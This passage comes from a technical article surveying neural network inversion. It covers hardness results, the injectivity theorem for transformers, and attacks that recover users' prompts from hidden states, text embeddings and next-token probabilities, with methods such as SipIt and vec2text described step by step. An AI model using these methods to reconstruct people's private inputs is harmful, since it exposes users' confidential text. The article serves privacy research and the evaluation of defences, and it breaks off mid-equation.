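For privacy, whether an output reveals the original input matters more than whether an attacker can find some preimage. Wurm formulates this as the problem of deciding, given a network, a region A of allowed inputs, a region B of outputs and a distance δ, whether all inputs in A that the network maps into B lie within δ of each other. If they do, an output in B reveals the input to within δ.

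Wurm proved that this problem is co-NP-complete. A problem is in co-NP if a "no" answer is quick to check given the right evidence, which here is a pair of inputs that the network maps into B but that are more than δ apart.

The hardness proof adds an input t between 0 and 1 that the network ignores, and sets δ = 1/2. If some x lands in B, so do (x, 0) and (x, 1), which are a distance of 1 apart, so the answer is "no". If nothing lands in B, there are no inputs to compare and the answer is trivially "yes". Answering the question is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether the network can reach B.

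Wurm acknowledges in a footnote that this argument works only because preimages can be empty. In practice, somebody has observed the output, so at least one input produces it. Wurm leaves that case open.

A small change to the formula seems to settle the question in the worst case. Add a new variable s, append "or s" to every clause, and add a clause "not s or y" for each original variable y. Setting every variable to 1 solves the new formula. Any other solution has s = 0 and therefore solves the original formula. We also restrict the inputs to the range from 0 to 1 and give the network a second output, Σ|2zᵢ − 1|, which equals the number of variables only if every input is a bit. The preimage then consists of exactly the solutions of the new formula. It is never empty, and it contains two points at least 1 apart exactly when the original formula has a solution. But this is another network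 designed to be difficult, so we can learn little from it about the networks people use.

### Random weights in expanding layers

Inversion is much easier if the weights are random and each layer is much wider than the one before. Lei and colleagues proved that, for independent Gaussian weights and layer widths that grow by a factor of at least 2.1, solving one system of linear equations per layer recovers the exact input, with a failure probability that shrinks exponentially in the number of inputs k.

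Each unit is on with probability 1/2, so a layer with k inputs and 2.1k units has about 1.05k units on. Each of these gives a linear equation in the k unknown inputs, and k random equations are enough to determine them. The attacker works backwards from the output, recovering one layer's input at a time.

Lei and colleagues tested linear programming on random networks with 250 hidden units and 600 outputs, with 200 runs for each number of inputs. Linear programming succeeded in every run with up to 109 inputs. This roughly matches the argument above, since about 125 of the 250 hidden units are on. Gradient descent, which starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the error, failed completely with 60 or more inputs.

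But gradient descent also has guarantees. Duman Keles and Hegde credit Hand and Voroninski with an early proof that a gradient-based method inverts shallow, expanding random networks in polynomial time. According to Lei and colleagues, a later analysis of gradient descent required each layer to expand by a factor that grows with the logarithm of k, while their own method needs only a constant factor.

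The method also worked on a small trained network that generates handwritten digits and has 20 inputs, 60 hidden units and 784 output pixels. Even with noise added to the picture, linear programming recovered the input accurately most of the time, while gradient descent usually got stuck. The theorem does not cover this network, because its weights are not random.

These results depend on the layers getting wider. Hash functions and classifiers compress their inputs, and a narrow layer has too few active units to determine its input. For some random compressing networks, finding collisions appears to be hard even on average.

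Another way to make inversion easy is to replace ReLU with leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant c instead of turning them into zero. Anyone can undo this by dividing negative outputs by c. As Lei and colleagues note, linear algebra then inverts every layer whose weight matrix loses no information about its input. This does not remove the worst-case difficulty, because two leaky units can imitate one ReLU:

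leaky(z) + c · leaky(−z) = (1 − c²) · ReLU(z)

Any hard ReLU network therefore becomes an equally hard leaky one with twice as many hidden units.

### Bounding the preimages of actual networks

Engineers who certify networks often need to know about every input that leads to a certain kind of output, such as all the positions from which a controller would steer a drone into an obstacle. This set of inputs is called the preimage. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix et al., 2023) presents an algorithm, INVPROP, that computes a region that provably contains the preimage. For a chosen direction c, INVPROP finds a lower bound on c·x over all inputs x in the preimage. Each bound rules out part of the input space, and bounds in many directions together enclose the preimage.

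Finding the exact limit is NP-hard, so INVPROP relaxes the problem. Suppose a unit's total z is known to lie between l < 0 and u > 0. The algorithm then allows the unit's output to be any number that is at least 0, at least z and at most

u(z − l)/(u − l)

This makes the problem linear. The limit may be looser than necessary, but it is always valid.

On a standard control problem, INVPROP worked back ten time steps from an obstacle in 18 seconds and enclosed the preimage in a region 1.46 times its true volume. The best earlier tool took 43 seconds and produced a region about 4,000 times the true volume. The controller had only 21 units. Kotha and colleagues also tested INVPROP on an image network with 167,000 units, trying to prove that no input close to a given image produces a wrong answer. Of 116 difficult cases, an existing verifier settled 48 within the five-minute limit. Adding INVPROP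 settled six more and left 62 undecided.

Other tools can also find polytopes that lie entirely inside the preimage. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) introduced this approach, and *PREMAP* (2024) developed it further. In *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) extended it to convolutional networks, which are commonly used to process images. But they let only a small patch of each image vary, from 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels out of 32 × 32, and allowed ten minutes per case.

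These tools are made for outputs that a fair share of inputs produce, so they are poorly suited to attacking a hash, even though any point in one of the polytopes is a preimage. The program of Björklund and colleagues estimates volumes from random samples, and when working from the inside it can discard any part of the input space in which no sample lands in the preimage. For a good 128-bit hash, only about one random input in 2^128 would produce a given value, so the program would discard everything at the start.

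### NP-hard to invert but not one-way

The formula network above is NP-hard to invert, but it is not a one-way function. The hard case is finding an input that gives the output m, which means all m clauses are true. But in the definition of a one-way function, the attacker receives the output of a random input. A random assignment typically makes about 7/8 of the clauses true, and many other assignments make the same number true, so the attacker can draw random assignments until one gives the right output.

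If an output y comes up with probability p(y), this takes 1/p(y) draws on average. Averaging again over the random target gives

Σ p(y) · 1/p(y) = number of possible outputs ≤ m + 1

For a formula with 1,000 clauses, the attacker needs at most 1,001 draws on average, even if finding an input whose output is 1,000 is infeasible.

Cryptography also needs a way to generate hard networks at random. Building them from formulas would require a procedure that randomly generates a formula along with a hidden solution, where the formula is almost always hard to solve. Nobody knows how to derive such a procedure from P ≠ NP.

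Hard networks may not be rare. Wurm describes a 2026 result by Soltanalian on exact verification of ReLU networks, a task closely related to inversion. Adding random noise to every weight and bias does not make the task easy, unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm. But Soltanalian adds the noise to a worst-case network, so the result does not apply to networks whose weights are drawn entirely at random or trained on data.

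Li and colleagues' theorem does not show that inputs are hard to recover when a network's internal representations of them are close together. The hard networks in the theorem encode formulas, and the proof does not use closeness. Li and colleagues nevertheless used the theorem to motivate a training method that pushes the representations of different inputs closer together, and wrote that when the representations are close, recovering the real input in polynomial time is impossible.

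The experiments give the method some support. On handwritten digits, the average similarity between originals and reconstructions fell from 0.64 to 0.14 on a scale where 1 means identical, while the network's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.6%. But the attacker in that test used gradient descent, which usually got stuck on the digit generator that linear programming could invert.

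## Whether a network's output determines its input

The hardness results above concern how much computation it takes to find an input. But as with the single neuron, many inputs may fit an output equally well, and then no amount of computation would recover the original. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) separates uniqueness from computational difficulty for language models. If no two texts produce the same internal states, only one text is correct, and the difficulty is computing it. This section covers whether the input is unique, which depends largely on whether inputs are continuous, like idealised pixel values, or discrete, like text.

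### Different images with identical features

Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks*, used the same conditions as the linear program above, an equation for each unit that is on and an inequality for each that is off, to work out what shapes a set of preimages can take. Consider a layer with two inputs and three units:

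ReLU(x₁ + x₂), ReLU(x₁ − 3), ReLU(x₂ − 3)

If the outputs are 2, 0 and 0, then x₁ + x₂ = 2 and neither input exceeds 3, so the preimages form the line segment from (−1, 3) to (3, −1). Without the third unit, x₂ could rise without limit while x₁ fell, and the preimages would form an infinite ray. If the outputs are 6, 2 and 0, the first two units are on, and the only solution to their equations is (5, 1).

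The output of a ReLU layer with n inputs determines the input if the active units supply n independent linear equations. Otherwise, barring a coincidence, many inputs give the same output, and they fill a polyhedron. This polyhedron is bounded only if the inactive units block every direction the equations leave free, which requires more inactive units than there are free dimensions.

Behrmann and colleagues examined preimages in a network trained to recognise handwritten digits, with 784 input pixels and 3,500 units in the first layer. When an image switched on at least 784 of those units, its output had a single preimage. When it switched on between 723 and 784, the set of preimages was bounded in some cases and unbounded in others. Below 723, the set was always unbounded.

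A second network had only 100 units in its first layer, so the layer's output left at least 684 directions in the space of images unconstrained by any equation. Behrmann and colleagues picked test images that switched on very few units, including a "3". They then used linear programming to search the preimages of the 3's first-layer output for the image that best matched a "6", keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. The result looks like a 6, and another search produced something like a 4. All three images have the same first-layer output, and the later layers receive nothing else, so the network must give them the same label. The new images are second preimages that a person would read as different digits. Because the starting images were favourable, other digits may not have such convincing second preimages.

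A layer of leaky ReLUs can avoid exact collisions, but Behrmann and colleagues point out that this replaces them with near-collisions, in which a large change to the input hardly changes the output.

### The injectivity theorem for language models

A decoder-only transformer, the design behind most chatbots, keeps a vector called a hidden state for each token. In each layer, an operation called attention updates each token's state with a weighted average of information from that token and the ones before it. The model predicts the next token from the last token's state in the final layer.

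Some of these operations lose information about real-valued vectors. Layer normalisation, for example, subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates, so adding 5 to every coordinate does not change the result. But there are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, and two of them collide only if their states are exactly equal. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that such a collision has probability zero in exact arithmetic.

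Let r(s; θ) be the last token's final state when a model with weights θ reads the prompt s. The initial weights come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and training then takes any fixed number of gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. With probability 1, the trained weights satisfy

r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ) for all prompts s ≠ s′ within the model's length limit.

The proof relies on real-analytic functions, which equal a convergent power series near every point. Polynomials and the exponential function are real-analytic, and so are sums, products and compositions of such functions, and quotients whose denominator is never zero. A transformer is built from functions like these, so the hidden state is a real-analytic function of the weights. ReLU is not real-analytic because it has a corner at zero, but Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed 18 language models and found that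 all of them use smooth, real-analytic alternatives.

For two fixed prompts, define

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

This function is zero exactly at the weights for which the two prompts collide. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, meaning a set with no volume, like a curve in a plane. For example, sin θ is zero only at multiples of π, and a random real number has probability zero of being one of them. ReLU(θ) is not real-analytic, because it has a corner at 0, and it is zero on half of the number line.

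To show that h is not zero everywhere, it is enough to find one choice of weights that separates the two prompts. If the prompts differ in their last token or their length, the weights can be chosen so that only the token and position vectors have an effect, and these vectors can be made to differ. If the prompts differ earlier, one attention head can copy information from the first differing token to the last position. So for each pair of prompts, the set of weights that cause a collision has zero volume. Since there are finitely many pairs, the set of weights that cause a collision for at least one pair also has zero volume.

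Nikolaou and colleagues show that training a transformer by gradient descent has zero probability of moving its weights onto this bad set. A gradient step on a loss L maps θ to θ − η∇L(θ), and some steps destroy information. On the loss θ², a step size of 1/2 sends every starting value to 0, whereas a step size of 1/4 only halves it. To rule out such a collapse for transformers, they show that the determinant of the step's derivative matrix is nonzero for at least one setting of the weights. Because the determinant is real-analytic, it can then be zero only on a set without volume. Elsewhere, a step can stretch or bend a region of weights but cannot flatten it. The weights therefore still have a density after every step, which keeps the probability of hitting the bad set at zero however the training examples are chosen.

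Someone who sets the weights by hand can still cause collisions. For example, if they give two tokens the same embedding vector, swapping one token for the other does not change the network's output.

The same argument extends to the model's output. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a proof that two different prompts almost surely lead to different probability distributions for the next token. Identifying a prompt this way requires the whole distribution, because a single output token has perhaps 128,000 possible values, far too few to distinguish all possible prompts.

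Most vectors are not the hidden state of any prompt, because finitely many prompts produce only finitely many states. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) applies this to steering, in which engineers change a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its hidden states. The altered states almost surely have no preimage among real prompts.

*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (Von Strauss, 2025) extends the theorem to every layer. At each layer, the model is either non-injective for all weights or injective for almost all weights. Von Strauss acknowledges that the proof does not cover gradient clipping or low-precision weight updates, which engineers often use in training. Weights on a computer also lie on a finite grid, which has measure zero, so the exceptions allowed by "almost all" could include every point on the grid. The theorem therefore describes an idealised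 transformer with real-valued weights, and whether it carries over to an actual model is an empirical question.

### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, other text collections and Python code, and compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion pairs in all. They counted two states as colliding if they were less than 10⁻⁶ apart. No model had a collision at any layer. The smallest distances they found in four of the models were:

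| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

The distances grow with depth, but so do the hidden states. Von Strauss made similar measurements on Llama and Qwen models and found that the distances, when divided by the average length of the state vectors, stayed roughly constant from layer to layer.

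The closest pairs were nearly identical texts. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, they were mostly Python snippets that differed only by a few blank lines at the end.

In a second search, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts whose states were closest together, appended every token in the vocabulary to each prompt, and compared the results. They again found no collision. They report more than 343 billion comparisons for each of two models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B. This figure matches Gemma's vocabulary, which gives about 34 billion pairs of tokens per prompt, and suggests that they compared only continuations of the same prompt. If so, the two inputs in each pair differed only in their last token. GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would give only about 13 billion pairs across the ten prompts.

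They also tried prompts that should lead to the same prediction. They put 10,000 different Wikipedia passages before an unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox and a lazy dog, so that the next word was always "dog". The two closest final states were still 3.5 apart in Mistral-7B and 6.2 apart in Llama-3.1-8B.

Finding no collisions in these searches is weaker evidence of injectivity than the number of pairs suggests. A random function with 64-bit outputs would almost certainly produce no collisions in either search, since the chance of any collision among 343 billion pairs is about 2 in 100 million. Yet such a function is far from injective, because four-token prompts alone outnumber the possible outputs. *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (2026), which found no identical pairs among the embeddings of sampled DNA sequences, states that a finite check of this kind does not establish injectivity.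 The measured distances are more informative, but only about prompts like those sampled.

Nikolaou and colleagues repeated the test on models whose weights had been rounded to 8 or 4 bits (the INT8 and FP4 formats), a common way to save memory, and still found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest final-layer distance was 1.274 at full precision, 6.597 with 8-bit weights and 2.281 with 4-bit weights. The full-precision figure is about twice the one in the table above, so the two tests presumably used different prompts or settings. They write that rounding more than doubles the smallest distance. In their results, this is true of all three models at 8 bits, but only of Phi-4-mini at 4 bits. With 4-bit weights, the distance grew by a factor of about 1.8 in Llama-3.1-8B and 1.5 in Mistral-7B.

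The distances may also be larger only because the states have become larger. More importantly, rounding the weights changes the model slightly but does not round its hidden states to 4 bits, so the test shows little about the effect of storing the states coarsely.

### Prompts whose states almost coincide

A set of weights can satisfy the injectivity theorem even if two prompts have states only 10⁻¹⁰⁰ apart. The proof gives no lower bound on this distance, and some prompts do have extremely close states.

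Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, studied prompts that end in a long run of the same token. They proved that if information about position fades with distance, repeating the last token once more changes the final state by an amount that shrinks towards zero as the prompt gets longer. The change shrinks because attention computes averages. If a head gives equal weight to every token in a 0 followed by 20 ones, the average is 20/21, or about 0.9524. With 21 ones, it is 21/22, or about 0.9545. The bfloat16 format, a 16-bit format common in language models, rounds both to 0.953125.

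Barbero and colleagues compared Gemma 7B's final states for a string of ones and for the same string with an extra one. At around 50 digits, the difference between the states was already close to the limit of machine precision. The states converged more slowly with random digits, and inserting a comma after every third digit kept them well apart.

Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, proved a more general result. It covers decoder-only transformers whose position information stays within fixed bounds, which includes most modern language models. For every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, for prompts α and β of any equal length with the same last token,

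if α and β differ in at most a share δ of their tokens, then ‖T(α) − T(β)‖ ≤ ε

where T is the distribution for the next token. Since δ does not depend on the length, near-collisions are easy to construct if prompts can be arbitrarily long. Someone who wants outputs within ε of each other takes a prompt of more than 1/δ tokens and changes any one of them except the last.

The theorem does not give the value of δ for an actual model, and actual models have a length limit. As a practical test, Pasten and colleagues gave several models a string of 190 zeros and 100 versions of it, each with one digit changed. None of the changes altered any model's predicted next token, though the outputs behind those predictions may still have been measurably different.

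*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) bounds how far changing one token can move the final state, and uses the bound to show that, under some conditions, even transformers with infinite precision cannot carry out every possible computation.

Near-collisions also occur between short prompts. *TIDE* (2026) ran pairs of sentences that differed in one token through a Llama-type model with about a billion parameters. For the pairs tested, the hidden states stayed close until the last few layers, and some pairs of number tokens remained close even in the final layer. Rare tokens get little training, and their vectors end up small and noisy. These near-collisions resemble the collision that Nikolaou and colleagues built by hand from two identical token vectors, but here training made the states similar rather than identical.

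The collision searches sampled ordinary text and code, so their results are consistent with these findings. But cryptographers assume the attacker chooses the inputs, and an attacker looking for a near-collision would start with long runs of repeated digits.

### Rounding and counting

Because a computer stores each hidden state in a fixed number of bits, long prompts must collide. A rough count, which does not come from any of the papers, shows when this happens. A final state in Llama-3.1-8B consists of 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits each, that makes 65,536 bits, so there are at most 2^65,536 possible states. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries log₂ 128,000 ≈ 17 bits. Prompts of n tokens therefore outnumber the states once

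17n > 65,536, which means n > about 3,900.

The model accepts prompts of up to about 128,000 tokens, or about 2.2 million bits. At that length, an average state would have around 2^2,100,000 preimages, most of them gibberish. Meaningful text carries fewer bits per token because it is fairly predictable. At 4 bits per token, for example, meaningful prompts would outnumber the states only beyond about 16,000 tokens.

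Some collisions should exist in much shorter prompts. If the model spread prompts over the states at random, the first would appear at about half the length, or 1,900 tokens, for the same reason that a birthday search needs only 2^(n/2) trials. But finding one by blind search would take around 2^32,768 trials, so the counting argument shows only that collisions exist.

The count also applies only to the last token's state. If someone has the states of all tokens, each additional token adds 17 bits to the prompt and 65,536 bits to the data, so the limit never applies. SipIt, Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm for recovering prompts, needs the states at every position.

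Nikolaou and colleagues argue that a company storing hidden states is in effect storing its users' text and should have the same legal duties. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) accepts the theorem and describes any system that stores or transmits hidden states as handling a functionally lossless copy of the input. Comparing the number of possible inputs with the number of possible stored values does not rule out an exact copy in caches that keep data for every token. But a search engine that stores one vector for a 10,000-token document may not have an exact copy, because there can be more possible documents of that length than possible vectors.

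Von Strauss tested directly what happens when hidden states are rounded. The margin m of a set of prompts is the smallest distance between any two of their states. If every state moves by less than m/2, no two can meet. If states may move by m/2 or more, the closest pair can meet at its midpoint, so m/2 is exactly the limit. Rounding each of d coordinates to a multiple of δ moves a state by at most √d · δ/2, which means that rounding is safe whenever

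δ < m/√d

For Llama-3.1-8B, √d is 64, so the rounding step has to be less than 1/64 of the margin.

Von Strauss tested 100,000 texts from film reviews and web pages and found no collisions in Llama or Qwen models at 16 bits per number, or after rounding the states to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced 1,713 colliding pairs in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, mainly in the deeper layers.

The counting limit cannot explain these collisions, because 4-bit states still have 2^16,384 possible values. The likely cause is the rounding method, which used a single step size for each layer, based on the largest coordinate. If that coordinate is 100, the step is 200/15, or about 13.3, and everything between −6.6 and 6.6 becomes zero. Von Strauss notes that separate scales for different coordinates could reduce the distortion. So 4-bit storage might not always cause collisions, but the test shows that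 states can become identical even when there are enough bits to keep them distinct.

### Inputs that are not text

The theorem also depends on prompts being made of tokens. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, objects that language models are not invertible if the inputs are unrestricted. A program with access to a model's internals can bypass the vocabulary and feed in arbitrary d-dimensional vectors. An input of n such vectors contains n · d real numbers, which the model maps to a final state of d numbers. No continuous function from a higher-dimensional space to a lower-dimensional one is injective, so exact collisions exist for any weights when n is at least 2. Real-valued inputs also broke the natural AES network.

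This means a system that accepts vectors directly cannot rely on the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues. It does not refute the theorem, which they state for token sequences.

Badger also considers injectivity on a finite set of texts too weak to be useful, because almost every model in use has it. The paper therefore proposes calling a model invertible only if someone can find the inverse with a realistic amount of computing, which it sets at about 24 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip.

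To test this, Badger trained separate networks to reconstruct a text from its last-token state. For a Llama model with about a billion parameters, these networks recovered 35% of the tokens in 16-token texts but only 5% in 512-token texts. The size of the vector was not the obstacle, because when Badger trained a small transformer specifically to make its texts recoverable, the reconstruction got 95% of the tokens right in 256-token texts.

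Badger concludes that the states of ordinary language models contain little information about their input, but in the strict sense this doesn't follow. A 512-token prompt carries at most about 8,700 bits, which would fit in a much smaller state than the one counted above. A model's state may well determine the prompt uniquely even though the trained network could not reconstruct it.

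## Recovering the inputs of trained models in practice

How much of the input an attacker can recover depends mainly on what the attacker has access to. Badger's networks received only a single hidden state. Some attackers have the hidden states of every token, and others have only the text of the model's reply.

Attackers use two methods to recover a model's input from its output. In a search, they guess an input, run the model on it, compare the result with the output they hold, and adjust the guess. Alternatively, they train a second network on many pairs of inputs and outputs to turn outputs back into inputs. Both methods come from research on image networks. In 2015 Mahendran and Vedaldi searched for images that produce given internal features, and in 2016 Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a network to rebuild images from their features. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and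 Lopes, 2026) notes that this work showed that the features keep more information than people expected.

### Hidden states at every position

*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways hidden states reach outsiders. Some systems run the first layers of a model on the user's device and send the hidden states to a server, which runs the remaining layers. Others pass hidden states to an outside auditor who checks the model for errors or misuse. In both cases the recipient gets the hidden states of all the tokens but not the text.

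Because attention only looks backwards, the state at position t depends on the first t tokens and on nothing after them. Nikolaou and colleagues use this in their algorithm SipIt, which recovers a prompt from left to right:

1. Run the model on single tokens until one of them produces the leaked state at position 1. That token is the first token of the prompt.
2. Run the model on the known first token followed by a candidate second token, and change the candidate until the result matches the leaked state at position 2.
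3. Continue in the same way to the end of the prompt.

With a vocabulary of |V| tokens, each position takes at most |V| trials, so recovering a prompt of T tokens takes at most T · |V| trials. Guessing the whole prompt at once could take up to |V|^T. For 20 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, the maximum is about a million trials when recovering one token at a time, compared with about 10^94 when guessing whole prompts. By the injectivity theorem, only the right candidate matches at each step, with probability 1. Recovery still works if the leaked states contain errors, as long as each error is smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

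A million trials is still slow, so SipIt uses gradient descent to order the candidates. It replaces the unknown token with an adjustable vector and updates the vector to bring the model's state closer to the leaked one. After each step, it tests the untried token nearest to the vector.

Nikolaou and colleagues tested SipIt on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, a tenth of which were random tokens. It recovered every token and took 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying the candidate tokens in random order also recovered everything, but took 65 minutes per prompt. HardPrompts, an earlier gradient method that searches for the whole prompt at once, ran for 102 minutes per prompt and recovered nothing. Deeper layers offered little protection, since SipIt's running time rose only slightly from the first layer to the last.

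SipIt also recovered all 50 test prompts of 10 tokens from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits. It tested only about 60 of Mistral's 32,000 tokens per position and about 270 of Llama's 128,255, roughly 0.2% of each vocabulary. Nikolaou and colleagues take this as evidence that SipIt withstands the noise from rounding. But an attacker who runs the same rounded model gets the same rounded states, so the test may have involved very little noise.

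Słowikowski and Majewski, in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a variant that checks real tokens only once per position. It adjusts the vector for a fixed number of steps, then checks the real tokens nearest to it and picks the nearest one if none matches. They used GPT-2 Small and 10-token prompts from a collection of web pages.

| Search steps | Candidates checked | Prompts tested | Prompts recovered exactly |
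|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100 | 100 | 35.0% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 450 | 66.9% |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 200 | 97.5% |

They credit the last improvement to the wider choice of candidates, but the number of steps also doubled. In a separate test with 2,000 candidates, 2,000 steps gave about 84%, so the longer search probably accounts for around half of the gain. The failures come from the attacker's limited budget, since checking all 50,257 candidates would be brute force, which always works. SipIt itself recovered all of the first 100 prompts and took 0.65 seconds per token, compared with 30.6 for the most accurate version of the variant.

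The variant failed mostly on very common tokens such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Of the 542 wrong tokens, 417 began with a space, as most English words do in GPT-2's vocabulary. Słowikowski and Majewski explain that the vectors of common words lie close together, so a small error leads to the wrong neighbour, while names, technical terms and digits stand apart. If so, the sensitive parts of a text are the easiest to recover. However, common words also occur most often, so the error counts alone don't show that they are harder to recover. The 542 errors also occurred in only about 150 prompts, which suggests that many of them resulted from an earlier mistake.

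An attacker can detect such a mistake because only the right token reproduces the leaked state almost to the last digit. By the end of a prompt, the total mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger for failed recoveries than for correct ones.

### Longer prompts, hidden weights and added noise

SipIt needs the model's weights because it has to run the model on each guess. Dong and colleagues also attacked models whose weights they treated as secret. They trained a translation network on pairs of texts and hidden states, and for prompts of around 1,000 tokens it reached a token F1 score of 81.6 out of 100. Token F1 measures how many tokens the guess and the original share. With access to the weights, they adjusted the input vectors of all positions together and recovered a readable but inexact copy of a 4,112-token medical conversation from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B, with a score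 of 86.9.

*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* describes a network trained to reconstruct 32-token passages from GPT-2 Small's middle-layer hidden states for all their tokens. It recovered 94% of the passages exactly.

The natural defence is to add random noise to the states before they leave the system. With noise of equal strength in every coordinate, the network still recovered 22.6% of the passages. It recovered none when the noise had the same nominal strength but was larger in the coordinates that matter less for the model's predictions. But noise that hides the text also tends to damage those predictions. The same paper tested 1,536 combinations of noise, model and layer against an attacker who looks for the right passage in a list of about 50,000. None of them preserved the model's top prediction at least half the time while also making the attacker fail at least half the time.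 Dong and colleagues likewise found that none of the four defences they tried stopped their black-box attack without badly damaging the model's usefulness.

### Text embeddings

Search systems often store a vector for each text, called an embedding, produced by a model trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. In 2023 Morris and colleagues showed that an attacker can recover text from its embedding, which many engineers assume is impossible. In their attack, vec2text, a trained network turns the embedding into a first guess at the text. The attacker then computes the guess's embedding, and a second trained network uses the guessed text, both embeddings and the difference between them to propose a better guess. This repeats until the embeddings stop getting closer. The attacker must be able to submit texts to the embedding model but doesn't need its weights. In the best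 case, vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

Elaasar and Lopes applied vec2text to two newer commercial models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and to GTR-base, an older open model that Morris and colleagues had also attacked. They used 800 texts of each kind, all 60 to 80 characters long, and ignored differences in capitalization and leading or trailing spaces.

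| Recovered exactly | OpenAI | Mistral | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

These rates are far below 92%, but that doesn't mean newer embeddings are safer. GTR-base, an older model, had the lowest rates of all. Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five rounds of correction, followed only one guess at a time, and tested the attack on texts from different sources than the web passages they had trained it on. An attacker who used more rounds and followed several guesses at once would probably do better. Training the attack on OpenAI's model took about 61 hours on five graphics cards, which a small company could afford.

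The high rate for health-related instructions may partly reflect guessing. Many of them follow patterns such as "What are the symptoms of…", which a language model can complete with little information from the embedding. Elaasar and Lopes ran no control in which the attack received the wrong embedding, so we cannot tell how much of the text came from the embedding rather than from what the network had learned about English.

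Reconstructions often preserve the meaning of a text even when they get the wording wrong. For every model, reconstructions of ordinary prose averaged at least 87 out of 100 on a standard measure of similarity in meaning. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), which re-examined the original vec2text results, defines the attacker's goal as a text approximately equal to the original. An approximate match is a more useful standard than an exact one for someone whose medical question leaks.

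### The last token's hidden state

The last token's state in a language model is also a single vector. It almost surely identifies the prompt, but SipIt cannot use it. An attacker who has only this state can check a complete guess by running the model, but cannot check the first token without knowing the rest. The attacker therefore cannot search one position at a time and faces |V|^T possible prompts.

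Nikolaou and colleagues leave to future work an efficient algorithm for reconstructing a prompt from the last token's state alone. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* is therefore mistaken in stating that SipIt does this in linear time. The problem still appears to be open, since later attacks on a single state recover only part of the text or its general meaning.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2025), in *Rep2Text*, trained a small network to convert the last token's state into input vectors for a second language model, which then writes out the text. The system recovered between 45% and 64% of the words in 16-token passages from Wikipedia, depending on the models. For Llama-3.1-8B, recovery fell from about 60% for 8-token passages to 36% for 64-token ones. When they trained the system on states paired with unrelated texts, its performance collapsed, so the recovered words did not come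 only from the second model's knowledge of English.

The topic was much easier to recover than the wording. Rep2Text reproduced a passage about the actor Phil LaMarr, born on January 24, 1967, almost perfectly. From the same state, a version of vec2text produced text about an actor called David A. Smith, born on December 16, 1964. For a passage about film submissions to the 37th Academy Awards, Rep2Text produced text about the 80th.

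Vec2text's second network, which makes it effective on embeddings, hardly helped here. Even 50 rounds of correction left the results unchanged or slightly worse. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the last token's state is a less informative signal for correcting a guess. This is plausible, because training pushes an embedding model to place similar texts near each other, so the distance between a guess's embedding and the target gives some indication of how good the guess is. A language model's last state only has to predict the next token, so a nearly correct guess might have a distant state.

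*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* compares recovery from one hidden state and from many fairly cleanly, using the same layer of GPT-2 Small and much the same decoder for both. The decoder recovered 94% of passages exactly from the states of all 32 tokens. From the last token's state alone, it recovered none exactly and got 7.8% of the tokens right, even after training on 500,000 examples.

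Partial recovery can be enough for an attacker. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes an attack that estimates a hidden state of a small Llama model from physical measurements of the device running it. A network trained on 2.68 million prompts then reconstructs the meaning of the user's prompt, though not necessarily its exact words.

### Next-token probabilities

Many services keep hidden states private but reveal the probability the model assigns to each possible next token. In *Language Model Inversion* (2023), Morris and colleagues showed that a trained network can often recover a hidden prompt from these probabilities. They also considered services that reveal only the most likely tokens, give one probability per request, or return only sampled text. An attacker can still work out the probabilities at a given position in these cases with enough queries.

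The full list of probabilities contains almost the same information as the last token's final state. In a typical model, the probability pᵢ of token i comes from

log pᵢ = wᵢ · h − log Z

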